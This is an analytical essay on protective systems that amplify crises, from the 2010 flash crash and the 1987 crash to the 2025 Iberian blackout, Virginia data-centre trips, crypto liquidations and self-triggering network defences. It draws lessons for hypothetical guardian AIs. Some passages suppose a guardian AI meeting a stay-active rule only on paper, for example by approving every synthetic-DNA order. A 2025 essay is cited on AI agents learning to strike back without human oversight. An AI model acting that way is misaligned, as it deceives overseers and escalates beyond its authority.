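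Firms also worried about a rule intended to protect investors, which lets exchanges cancel trades at obviously mistaken prices. Suppose a share stood at $40 at 2:40, and a firm bought it at $10 during the panic and sold it at $30 a few minutes later. If the exchanges cancelled the purchase but not the sale, the firm would owe a share it no longer had. It would have to buy one at the recovered price of $40, turning a $20 profit into a $10 loss. The exchanges did cancel all trades at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price, which in this example would include the purchase but not the sale. They agreed on that limit only after the market had closed, so firms could not have known it when deciding whether to buy. The cancellations rescued people who had sold for a cent, but uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled discouraged purchases that could have kept prices from falling that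 low.

The high-frequency traders and market makers in the E-mini limited how much they held at once, which protected them if the price moved against them. Kirilenko and colleagues infer these limits from the accounts' trading. Over the four days they studied, the two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a twelfth of the 75,000 on sale. The limits did not tighten on the day of the crash, and both groups bought as prices fell until they reached them. Most of the excess selling went to traders who could hold more, probably because many of them were selling shares at the same time to offset their purchases. The futures traders' limits, together with ordinary arbitrage, therefore passed the selling pressure to the share market. In the paper's terms, staying ready to trade costs money, so firms have little reason to keep enough capacity for a rare emergency.

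Wholesale dealers normally fill many orders from small investors out of their own stock, without sending them to an exchange. During the crash, many dealers protected themselves by sending most or all of these orders to the public exchanges, which added to the selling there when few buyers were left. Some of the orders were stop orders, which many small investors had placed to limit their losses. When prices dropped, these orders triggered more selling, which pushed the prices of some shares down further.

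The New York Stock Exchange had its own safeguard, a slow-trading mode. If a share's price moved too sharply, the exchange slowed trading in it and paused for a time so that more buyers or sellers could arrive. These episodes had been unusually frequent since about 1 p.m. Other exchanges had no such rule, so an order that met slow trading in New York could go to an exchange that had few buyers but was still trading at full speed. The regulators' preliminary hypothesis was that this mismatch had made matters worse, which Euromoney's *FX comment* found close to a statement of the obvious. The final CFTC and SEC report did not support the hypothesis, so the slow mode is a weak explanation of this crash, though it illustrates well how one market's safeguard might burden another.

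Exchanges also routed orders around one another. US rules generally required an exchange to respect a better price displayed elsewhere, but an exception called self-help let it ignore a rival whose systems were responding too slowly. Nasdaq was among the exchanges that used the exception against NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange owned by the same company as the New York Stock Exchange. This was sensible for each exchange, because an order sent to a stalled rival could get stuck while prices moved. But it also cut customers off from any buyers the rival still had. It is unclear how much this added to the fall.

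The strangest prices came from a rule that required market makers to offer to both buy and sell throughout the day. A firm that did not want to trade could comply with a stub quote, an offer so bad that the firm expected nobody to accept it. For a $40 share, it might offer to buy at one cent and sell at about $100,000. Stub quotes normally had no effect because better offers were available. But an investor who sells "at the market" accepts the best price available, and once the better offers to buy had gone, that price was one cent.

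Market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading in all shares, had existed since the late 1980s but were not triggered during the crash. They depended on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which was down by about 9 per cent at its lowest, and the first halt required a fall of 10 per cent. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules required 20 per cent after 2:30 p.m. The breakers also could not respond to a single share trading at one cent, because they measured only the average. The SEC soon introduced trading pauses for individual shares.

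By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. Firms had checked their data and found it sound, and buyers and sellers returned.

### The dispute over causes

The official report treated the 75,000-contract sale as the start of the chain of events, though not its only cause. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote the next day in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010). He pointed to the European news, the scarcity of buyers by mid-afternoon and the traders who spread the disruption between markets.

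CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected more strongly to blaming the sale. It said the order was legitimate, made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, and accounted for less than 9 per cent of trading while it was executing. It also said that more than half of the contracts were sold as the market was rising. The exchange had an interest in the answer, because a finding against ordinary large orders or fast trading would have threatened its business.

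The order's small share of trading volume is weak evidence that it did little harm. Volume included contracts that fast traders passed back and forth, and a program set to sell 9 per cent of volume will have a small share however much it sells. It is better to compare the order with demand from investors who meant to keep what they bought. Between 2:32 and 2:45, according to CFTC and SEC staff, longer-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, including the program's 35,000, while longer-term buyers bought only about 50,000. Without the program's sales, and if nobody else had behaved differently, longer-term demand would have roughly matched longer-term supply.

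CME's point about timing is stronger. The program sold faster during the recovery than during the fall, so its selling alone can't explain the direction of the price. The sale probably still contributed to the crash, because it reached a market that had already lost half its waiting buyers and whose professional traders had little room to buy more.

Accounts also differ on how aggressively the program sold. A limit order names a price and often waits for a buyer, whereas a market order takes the best price available. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program placed only orders that waited, which would make it harder to blame for driving the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen, two finance researchers who studied the program's trades, found that half its orders were limit orders and half were market orders. On that evidence, much of its selling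 did not wait for buyers.

Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on fragmentation, the division of trading in nearly the same thing among separate markets. They argue that the link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. Normally, arbitrage lets a seller of futures reach buyers in the share market indirectly. If arbitrageurs stop, E-mini sellers have to find all their buyers in the futures market. This seems to conflict with the official account, in which arbitrage was active enough to carry the fall from one market to the other. Both accounts could be right about different moments. The official report says that, in the last seconds before the pause, prices may have been moving too fast for arbitrageurs to buy enough. A connection between markets can both spread a disturbance and help absorb it, so neither cutting it nor keeping it is always safe.

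Much of the public argument was about the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues compared how 16 such accounts behaved on 6 May and on the three days before. For each second, they related the change in the traders' holdings to price changes over that second and the previous 20, then tested whether this relation was different while prices were falling in the crash. They found no significant overall change for the high-frequency traders, but they did find one for the slower market makers. This counts against the idea that the fast traders' programs began behaving erratically, although a statistical test can miss a real change in a period of less than 14 minutes.

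The fast traders may still have contributed to the crash. On ordinary days, traditional market makers tend to buy as the price falls, which softens the fall. In the very short run, the fast traders did the opposite, buying as prices rose and selling as they fell. On the three days before the crash, they made about 34 per cent of the purchases in which the buyer accepted a waiting offer. In the last 100 contracts before the price moved up, their share was nearly 58 per cent. They were good at taking the last offers at an old price before it changed. In a deep market, this costs slower traders a little money. When few orders remain, taking the last ones can move the price a long way. A program that has been harmless for years can therefore become harmful without any change to its rules.

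The study and the official report are not fully independent. The report's account of the E-mini drew partly on an early version of the study, and several of the study's writers had worked for the CFTC. Their agreement about the futures market is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources. The evidence on the share market comes largely from regulators' interviews with trading firms, which had a reason to describe their withdrawal as prudent.

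In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, with crimes including spoofing, which means creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash, he had placed about $200 million of orders to sell E-minis, and his software replaced or modified them 19,000 times before they were cancelled. The CFTC said that he was "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between buy and sell orders. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, so no court had to decide whether he had caused the crash.

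He was probably not the main cause. His orders came to a twentieth of the value of the mutual fund company's sale, and he had been using such methods since 2009, so the methods alone were not enough to cause a crash. His orders may still have made other traders' programs more cautious, because many programs treat a pile of waiting sell orders as a sign that the price will drop. If so, one person at home sent false signals to many automated systems at once, using software he had bought and altered.

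Protective withdrawal is the best supported of the mechanisms in the previous section. The firms described doing it, the exchanges' data show the sudden lack of buy orders, and it explains the one-cent trades, which the futures sale alone does not. There is also good evidence that the loop between volume and the selling program made the crash worse, although its strength is unknown. Growing oscillation has little support, since the market fell once and recovered instead of swinging ever wider. Nobody can rerun the afternoon with one factor removed, so estimates of how much each contributed will remain partly guesswork.

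The flash crash was not a unique event. Gao and Mizrach found breakdowns in market quality for US shares in every year from 1993 to 2011, and 2010 did not have an unusual number. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a sudden swing in the market for US government bonds on 15 October 2014. In their summary on an LSE blog, they call for mechanisms that prevent such crashes instead of interrupting them.

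### How far the comparison with guardians goes

The trading firms were trying to make money, and none had a duty to keep the whole market working. The E-mini market did not even have formal market makers obliged to keep offering prices. A guardian AI would have a public task and would presumably not abandon it to save its owner money. This difference weakens any direct prediction about guardians based on how the traders behaved.

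It matters less for the pauses, because firms paused out of doubt about the data as well as fear of losses. A careful designer would probably also make a guardian stop acting when its readings became implausible. A pandemic guardian that suddenly received reports of a thousand outbreaks might reasonably suspend its automatic quarantines until someone had checked whether its feed had been hacked. If other guardians used the same feed, or treated the suspension as a warning, they could all stop acting during the kind of emergency they were built to handle. Falling back on human operators would help only if there were enough of them. On 6 May, the firms that switched to manual trading had experienced staff at their desks but still had to stop trading many shares.

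An obligation to stay active would not necessarily solve this. The market makers who posted stub quotes were still formally meeting their obligation. A guardian required to stay in service at all times might likewise meet the requirement without protecting anyone, for example by approving every order for synthetic DNA because it could no longer check them.

The crash is much weaker evidence for mutual escalation. The programs sold, paused or sent orders elsewhere, but none tried to disable another, and no firm's defences treated a rival as an attacker. Guardians with authority to block networks or shut down laboratories could do more harm to each other than these traders could. The volume loop shows that two systems can drive each other on through a misleading measurement, but not how systems behave when each can interpret the other's actions as an attack.

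The comparison is most likely to mislead about recovery. Prices returned within the hour partly because the companies were worth much the same as before, so the low prices attracted buyers who realised they could profit. Exchanges then cancelled the most extreme trades, so an investor who had sold a $40 share for a cent got it back. A hospital that loses its network for 20 minutes can't undo what happened to its patients, and a missile launch can't be cancelled afterwards. Suspended defensive systems also wouldn't become more attractive to restart the longer they stayed off, so their designers would have to decide in advance what evidence should bring each one back, and in what order.

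## Have protective systems elsewhere brought down what they protected?

On 6 May 2010, safeguards added to the damage from a very large sale in an unsettled market. They played a bigger part in four other episodes: the US stock market crash of October 1987, the blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025, the sudden disconnection of data centres in Virginia in July 2024, and a wave of forced sales on cryptocurrency exchanges in October 2025. The Virginia case was a near miss, because the grid was almost unharmed. In all four, each safeguard protected something worth protecting, and many worked exactly as their owners had set them to.

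### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.6 per cent, its largest one-day percentage fall. Many big investors had protected their shares with "portfolio insurance", a trading rule with no insurer backing it.

An investor who fears a fall can buy a put option, a contract that gives the right to sell at a fixed price. Portfolio insurers imitated a put by selling shares, or futures contracts on a share index, as prices fell and buying them back as prices rose, so the investor had less at stake the further the market dropped. Selling low and buying high loses money on every swing. stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a recollection by someone who worked on the official inquiry, explains that customers accepted these losses because they would total less than the price of a put, provided share prices fluctuated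 less than option prices implied. The inquiry found that such rules covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares.

Suppose the rules cover $75 billion of shares, and each fund must sell 2 per cent of its original holding for every 1 per cent that prices fall. (The standard option formula gives roughly that rate for a year's protection in an ordinary market.) If bad news lowers prices by 3 per cent, the funds sell 6 per cent of $75 billion, or $4.5 billion. If each billion dollars of selling lowers prices by another 0.5 per cent, this sale lowers them by 2.25 per cent, which triggers a second sale of about $3.4 billion. The loop gain, the ratio of each fall to the one before it, is 2.25 ÷ 3 = 0.75. Together, the original fall and those that follow add up to 12 per cent, four times the original shock.

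A single fund with $1 billion would have a loop gain of only 0.01. Its managers could test the rule on any past market and find no noticeable effect on prices. The danger depended on how many funds used the rule and how many buyers were willing to buy. If buyers held back, so that each billion dollars of sales lowered prices by 0.8 per cent, the loop gain would be 1.2 and the selling would continue until the funds had nothing left to sell. The rule was also most expensive when it was most widely used, because its cost rose with the size of price swings. In the example, the funds' own selling causes nine percentage points of the twelve-point fall.

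Much of the selling was in the futures market, and arbitrageurs spread it to the share market, as they did again in 2010. The lower share prices then triggered more selling by the insurers' programs.

President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady commission after its chairman, to investigate the crash within two months. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), it concluded that portfolio insurance contributed both directly and indirectly to the severity of the crash. The direct contribution was the selling itself. A passage quoted in another Los Angeles Times column suggests that the indirect contribution came through a small number of aggressive traders at other institutions, who were encouraged by the selling of portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds. Anyone who knew the rule could predict that a fall would bring more selling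 and profit by selling first.

The futures regulator, the CFTC, disagreed. CFTC (1988) examined timed records of trades and argued that the "cascade theory" described at most a brief, limited realignment between futures and share prices, which was a result of the fall in share values and not its cause. CFTC's *Summary of Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) attributes the fall to an unprecedented change in investors' perceptions. The agency had an interest in clearing the futures market it supervised of blame, but it was right that a loop with a gain below 1 cannot start a crash without an outside shock. The two accounts differ mainly over how much of the fall came from the loop amplifying such a shock, and one day's trading does not provide enough evidence to determine that.

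The Associated Press' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988) reported that the commission called for one agency to oversee all the financial markets and for "circuit-breaker mechanisms" such as price limits and coordinated halts. The commission also wanted to narrow the gap between the 50 per cent deposit required to buy shares and the 12 per cent required for futures. Market-wide circuit breakers followed within about a year, but the single agency did not.

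### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the findings and calls the event the first of its kind. The blackout was distinctive because voltage rose too high.

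Voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and generators can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Because high voltage can damage a generator, a protective device disconnects the plant when the voltage passes a set limit. The plant then stops absorbing reactive power and the lines carry less power, so the voltage rises for the remaining generators. Each device measures its local voltage, and each disconnection pushes the readings at other plants closer to the limit.

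In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes of several minutes each. The trouble began when operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that both measures also raised the voltage in Spain. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage was low during the swings. At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was in use, and staff had to switch the rest on by hand.

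Over the next minute, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Spanish rules made these plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they also absorbed less. Smaller units cut output or disconnected as well, including some rooftop solar panels whose own protection responded to high voltage. The slides in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's account give the rest of the sequence:

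| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in several provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | – |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary lines to France disconnect | – |
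| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | everything |

Including the earlier reductions, the grid had lost more than 2,500 MW, equal to a tenth of Spanish demand, in about 78 seconds. It then collapsed completely, losing 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. Power took 16 hours to return in some regions of Spain.

This kind of cascade can happen only when normal conditions are close to the trip limits. In most of Europe, operators keep 400-kilovolt (kV) grids at or below 420 kV. Spanish rules allowed 435 kV, but some generators had to stay connected only up to that level, so operators could follow the rules and still have no margin. The panel also found that some devices tripped below the required level and others tripped without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

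*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body, presents the plant owners' side. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and argues that the first plants most likely disconnected while voltage on the main grid was still within limits. In places that voltage had risen by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, perhaps too fast for the transformers that normally adjust the voltage on the plants' side. This fits the first large loss, which Enlit, an energy industry site, traces to a device on the lower-voltage side of the Granada transformer. The review was paid for by Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies that had reason to direct attention to the grid operator. The panel's final report nevertheless found fault on both sides.

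Some details remain uncertain. At the time of its first report, the panel did not know why the Badajoz plants had disconnected. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes that the 435.4 kV reading at one of them might already have included the effect of the disconnection.

Spain and Portugal also had automatic defence plans for the whole grid, and these worked as designed. When generation is lost, frequency falls, and the plans restore the balance by cutting off customers. But cutting off customers also lightens the load on the lines, which raises voltage. EPRI thinks the plans may have made the overvoltage worse. Their designers had prepared for a power shortage, and the devices could not distinguish that from a different emergency with a similar symptom. Guardian AIs with narrow tasks could have the same problem.

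The voltage rise was also too short to count as a violation on the European scale for classifying incidents, which records one only after 30 seconds. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, states that Spanish voltage was more than 10 per cent above its reference level for 16 seconds.

The panel recommended that plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage they measure, that shunt reactors switch on automatically and that Spain adopt the 420 kV limit. The first change turns a positive feedback into a negative one, because a plant then absorbs more reactive power when the voltage is high. Spain had required plants to have this capability for many years but had not used it, according to slides by EPRI (2025). pv magazine's *Spain enables 50-plus renewable plants for real-time voltage control*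 (2026) reports that the grid operator began sending plants voltage instructions in real time on 17 March 2026. In July the regulator raised the payments for voltage control and let simpler plants contribute at fixed settings. El Español's *CNMC modifica procedimientos de operación para incentivar que las renovables participen* (2026) puts the variable cost at about €145 million a year if take-up is wide. By the end of October, 15,000 MW of renewable capacity had qualified out of a possible 32,500 MW, according to Acosta's *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (2026). Since the blackout, the operator has also scheduled more gas-fired plants to steady the voltage.

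### Data centres leaving the Virginia grid

Northern Virginia has a dense concentration of data centres. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line there and caused a short circuit. Within 82 seconds, demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 MW. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, reported its investigation in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025.

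Two protective routines had interacted. The first was part of the grid. Many short circuits clear by themselves, for example when a branch falls away, so the equipment disconnects a faulty line and then tries to reconnect it. On this line, it tried three times from each end. The fault was permanent, so the attempts caused more short circuits, for a total of six including the original. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but local voltage dropped to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

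The second routine belonged to the data centres, whose backup systems switch to batteries when the voltage dips and normally switch back once it recovers. Many sites also had a rule that after three dips within a minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until a person reconnects it. This is a reasonable precaution for a single building, because repeated dips may mean worse is coming. Slides from NERC (2025) call the rule "3 strikes you're out" and list wider awareness of it as a next step for the industry.

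The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW then disconnected from the grid at once and stayed off for hours. The grid's attempts to restore one line had caused all three dips. Neither the engineers who set the number of reconnection attempts nor those who set the number of dips that would trigger disconnection had made a mistake within their own system.

The loss did little harm. With less demand, frequency rose slightly, to 60.047 hertz, and voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal until operators switched off voltage-supporting equipment. Power Magazine points out that a data centre's event log would not record any of this as a problem. The operator of a site that switched over smoothly would conclude that its protection had worked.

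A larger event followed on 22 July 2026 on the grid that PJM runs in Virginia and much of the eastern United States. According to PJM's preliminary findings, a mechanical failure took one line out of service, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The loss of that load raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, somewhat less than the two groups combined. It rebalanced the system within nine minutes.

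In the 2024 event, most of the devices were counting voltage dips, and each disconnection raised the voltage, so it did not bring the remaining sites closer to their limit. In the 2026 event, some sites also reacted to high voltage, and the first disconnections pushed the voltage above those sites' upper limit. Whether a disconnection spreads depends on whether it moves other systems' measurements towards or away from their limits. Designers of several protective systems could check this for each pair in advance, at least for the measurements they knew about.

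Rules have followed slowly. NERC set up a task force in August 2024 and later issued a formal recommendation on large loads, which Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation* summarises. In January 2026 NERC (2026) published a second review, on cryptocurrency mines that cut their demand after ordinary faults. Six days before the 2026 event, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to write enforceable standards and submit the first by the end of that year. These will not yet require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, but PJM expects that requirement in 2027.

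### Forced sales on cryptocurrency exchanges

Cryptocurrency traders often bet on prices through perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date. A trader who deposits $1,000 might hold a $10,000 position in bitcoin. If bitcoin falls by 10 per cent, the deposit is gone and the exchange bears any further loss. To protect its solvency, the exchange uses software that monitors the market price and closes the position before that point, which traders call liquidation. But closing the position means selling, which lowers the price and brings other traders' positions closer to liquidation.

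If the price drops so fast that the software can close the position only at a loss of $1,200, the exchange is $200 short. An insurance fund covers the gap. When the fund runs out, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which *Autodeleveraging* (2025) calls a last-resort measure. The software picks a trader who has bet on a fall and closes that trader's position at the price where the loser's deposit ran out. The trader collects $1,000 instead of $1,200 and no longer has the bet.

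That bet may have been a safeguard. Suppose a fund owns bitcoin on one exchange, bought partly with borrowed money, and protects itself by betting against bitcoin on a second exchange. If the second exchange closes the bet, the fund loses its protection against further falls. It may then have to sell its bitcoin, which adds to the selling pressure on the first exchange. Each exchange's software measures only its own exchange's accounts, so it cannot allow for this effect.

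A market-wide fall on 10 and 11 October 2025 set off both mechanisms. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) cites reports of one of the largest liquidation cascades ever for these contracts, with auto-deleveraging across major exchanges including Binance and Hyperliquid. By the most widely quoted count, exchanges forcibly closed positions worth about $19 billion in roughly a day. That figure measures the size of the bets, so traders' losses were smaller.

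Several features of these markets strengthen the loop. In 2024, centralised exchanges handled about 3.3 times as much trading in perpetual futures as in the coins themselves, so forced sales can be large compared with the market absorbing them. Those exchanges usually liquidate positions in their own markets for the coins. Some also let traders back bets on several coins with one pool of collateral. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) explains that this links liquidation decisions, so a fall in one coin can force sales of another.

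It is harder to say how much of the October fall came from the loop. Hyperliquid's rules and its record of forced sales are public, but the record does not show what prices would have done without those sales. Research since then has concentrated on who should bear the losses. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* quotes an estimate that 95 per cent of trading takes place on exchanges that rank traders in a queue to have their positions closed. It proposes that exchanges instead choose the closures that leave them with the least remaining risk. This could make the last resort less arbitrary, but it would still protect each exchange separately.

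### Cascades, selling loops and human decisions

The 1987 crash is the clearest case of self-reinforcing selling. Portfolio insurers sold a little more after every fall, and would have bought again after a rise. The blackout was a threshold cascade. The crypto liquidations combined the two patterns. Each account closed once at its limit, as in a threshold cascade, but the damage spread through prices, as in 1987. The 2024 event in Virginia was mostly simultaneous action on a shared trigger. The 2026 event there also included a cascade, which stopped after one further wave.

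As in 2010, none of the defences treated another as an attacker. The four cases therefore provide little evidence about whether defensive systems escalate against each other, but they show that serious damage can occur without such escalation.

People contributed most in 1987, when the fall lasted all day and traders could choose to sell ahead of the insurers. In Spain, human decisions shaped the conditions beforehand. Regulators had allowed the thin margin, plant owners had chosen the settings, and operators had raised the voltage while calming the swings. Once the large disconnections began, Spain started to lose synchronism with the European grid in about 20 seconds, too soon for anyone to switch on the remaining reactors. Crypto traders had chosen how much to borrow, but software triggered the sales. In Virginia, people mattered afterwards, when staff had to reconnect the sites on the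 three-dip rule. This was slow, but it kept 1,260 MW of demand from returning at once, which NERC warns could have caused a new disturbance.

### How often the same devices work

Investigators write reports about failures, so a list of such cases is poor evidence of how reliable safeguards are. A general success rate is hard to calculate because the fires that relays prevent can't be counted. But the investigations also record many successes. In Virginia in 2024, the grid's protection correctly detected and cleared all six short circuits, the longest in 66 milliseconds. It also correctly detected and cleared the fault that set off the 2026 event. The devices caused trouble only because of how the data centres reacted, and those reactions protected the computers.

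In the blackout, the devices that disconnected Spain from France probably helped keep the failure from spreading. A small area of southern France lost power briefly, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. Similar disconnections spread the collapse inside Spain, but the one at the border contained it because the grid on the other side was large, stable and able to manage without the connection.

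The devices also limited the damage to what they protected. The British grid operator NESO explains that generators have these settings to protect their equipment from high voltage. If the Spanish plants had stayed connected and burned out, engineers could not have restored the grid in 16 hours. Auto-deleveraging took profits from solvent traders, but if the exchange had gone bankrupt, its customers could have lost their deposits too. Protective systems should therefore withdraw in some cases.

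A record of harmless operation can also give false reassurance. EPRI reports that high voltage had repeatedly caused Spanish generators and customers to disconnect in the years before the blackout, without a collapse. Each time, the device worked as intended, but the disconnection also showed that the grid was running too close to its limits. The expert panel now wants operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, including harmless ones.

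## Do automated cyber and military defences provoke one another?

In the crashes and blackouts described so far, no defence treated another as an attacker. Network security software and air defences routinely classify others as attackers, so they are a better test of whether automated defences escalate against each other. But the simplest loops between machines on a network involve no judgement about hostility.

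### Error messages, block pages and forged addresses

Many internet servers answer a message they can't interpret with an error message. If the error goes to another server that does the same, that server may fail to interpret it and return its own error, and the two can continue indefinitely. In *Loopy Hell(ow)*, Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024) identified about 296,000 servers that could fall into such loops. An attacker can start a loop by sending one server a single message with another server's address forged as the sender's, so that the first server replies to the second. Even the attacker cannot stop the loop once it starts, according to *Loop DoS*, an announcement by CISPA, the German research centre where the three work.

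The internet's designers expected that badly configured routers might pass packets of data around in endless loops, so they gave every packet a counter. Each router that forwards the packet lowers the counter by one, and routers discard the packet when the counter reaches zero. This does not stop loops between servers, which form one level higher. Each server's reply is a new packet with a fresh counter, so the counter never runs out, however long the two servers keep answering each other.

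To estimate the scale, Pan and colleagues sent test messages to servers, recorded the replies, and worked out which replies would set off which others. They then tested a random sample of the predicted pairs through a relay that kept the traffic low. For three widely used services, they found 249,000 vulnerable servers and 5.3 billion pairs that might loop, roughly one in six of all possible pairs among those servers. The tests suggested that about 88 per cent of the 5.3 billion would loop. Few of the technical standards for these services explicitly guard against loops. Some advise against answering an error with an error, but programmers are free to ignore the advice.

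In the simplest of these loops, each message produces one reply, so the loop gain is 1 and the servers keep replying to each other without escalating. The harm comes from the servers' speed and the number of loops an attacker can start at once. CISPA knew of no real attack of this kind when it announced the discovery in March 2024.

Unlike these servers, the filtering devices that companies and governments use to block forbidden websites are defensive. When a device detects a request for a forbidden site, it sends back a page saying that access is blocked. *Weaponizing Middleboxes for TCP Reflected Amplification* (Bock, Alaraj and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can forge a request so that the device sends this page to someone who never asked for it. The recipient's computer correctly replies that it has no such connection. A few devices responded to this reply by sending the page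 again, which triggered another reply. Some of the resulting streams lasted for days, often at the full speed of the device's connection. The victim's replies kept the attack going, although both machines were following routine precautions.

Bock and colleagues could not measure how much damage these loops might do without flooding other people's networks. Attackers later used filtering devices in reflection attacks. Akamai's *TCP Middlebox Reflection* reports attacks of up to 11 gigabits per second, and the Shadowserver Foundation's *Over 18.8 million IPs vulnerable to Middlebox TCP reflection DDoS attacks* (2022) indicates how many addresses could be used for more. But an attacker can bounce large replies off a device without creating a loop, so these attacks are not evidence that endless loops occur in practice.

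Attackers can also use forged addresses to make automatic blocking harm the people it protects. Intrusion-detection software can instruct a firewall to refuse all traffic from a suspicious address. Network Computing, a trade magazine, described how an attacker might send such software thousands of messages that appeared to come from every address owned by AOL, then a very large internet provider. The software would then block AOL's customers. Handley (2006), in *Internet Denial-of-Service Considerations*, adds that each automatic block takes up limited space in a router, so enough false alarms could leave no room to block a real attack. He also notes that some mail programs reduce spam by discarding messages from senders whose internet domain they cannot find. An attacker who overloads the servers that list a company's domain therefore also makes those programs discard the company's mail.

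In October 2024, for example, somebody sent connection attempts to machines around the internet under the forged addresses of Tor relays. Tor is a network of volunteers' computers, called relays, that pass on traffic to hide who is communicating with whom. Monitoring systems classified the attempts as a search for weak points and automatically sent complaints to the data centres that hosted the relays. Some hosts suspended or blocked the relays. Within three weeks investigators had traced the forged traffic and got it shut down. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a post on the Tor Project's blog, reports that a few relays went offline temporarily and that Tor's users were unaffected. In *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, a discussion among relay operators, one operator described a complaint based on just nine forged attempts over two days.

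The damage was slight, and the chain did not turn into a loop, because the relays did not block anyone in response. But the incident shows how a false accusation gains credibility as it passes between automated systems. The monitoring software treated the address on the message as genuine, and some hosting companies believed the complaint. A guardian AI that could disconnect suspects would face the same problem, since an enemy might find it easier to forge evidence against a vaccine laboratory than to attack it directly.

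### Defences that strike back

Active defence means protecting one's own systems by acting outside them, up to striking back at a suspected attacker. This makes a mistake more dangerous because it gives the suspect a reason to respond.

Until 2006, the Israeli company Blue Security ran a mild form of active defence against spam, which roughly half a million people joined. For each spam message a member received, the company's software automatically sent one opt-out request to the website the message advertised. A mailing that reached every member could bring half a million requests to a single site, even though the software sent only one per message. Blue Security said that several of the biggest spammers gave in and removed its members from their lists.

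One spammer retaliated in May 2006 by sending threatening emails to Blue Security's members and flooding its servers with traffic from hijacked computers. When its website became unreachable, the company redirected visitors to its blog, hosted by Six Apart. The flood of traffic then hit Six Apart too, taking its TypePad and LiveJournal blogging services offline for hours. Blue Security closed the service about two weeks after the attacks began. Its chief executive told Brian Krebs of the Washington Post that continuing would have meant a full-scale cyberwar, which the company had no authority to start.

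Only one side of this escalation was automatic; on the other, a person decided to retaliate to make the requests stop. The case is good evidence that a small automated response, multiplied by half a million users, can provoke a much larger response, but it doesn't show two programs escalating against each other. The bystanders suffered because of a step Blue Security took to keep its own site available, much as traders and power plants in earlier cases protected themselves by shifting a burden onto others.

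In August 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told James Bamford of Wired that the agency was working on a programme called MonsterMind. He said it would recognise the start of a foreign cyberattack from patterns in internet traffic, block the attack and fire back, all without human involvement. The NSA declined to comment, and no public document appears to confirm that the programme would fire back, so that claim rests largely on Snowden's word.

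Snowden's objection to the programme holds whether or not anyone built it. Attackers often work through other people's computers, so the apparent attacker may be innocent. In his example, someone in China makes an attack seem to come from Russia, and the United States shoots back at a Russian hospital. Russian defences would then detect a real American attack. The American response would have been a mistake, but Russia would be responding to sound evidence, and a better Russian detector would only make its reply more certain.

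The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argued in a 2025 essay that AI agents might learn to strike back without being programmed to. If one state used an agent to attack networks and another used one to defend them, the attacking agent might learn that more aggressive methods get it in faster, and the defending agent might learn that active defence protects its network better than passive defence. The essay warns that without human oversight and rules for managing escalation, the two could enter a "conflict spiral" of attacks with consequences in the physical world. It describes this as a possibility and reports no case.

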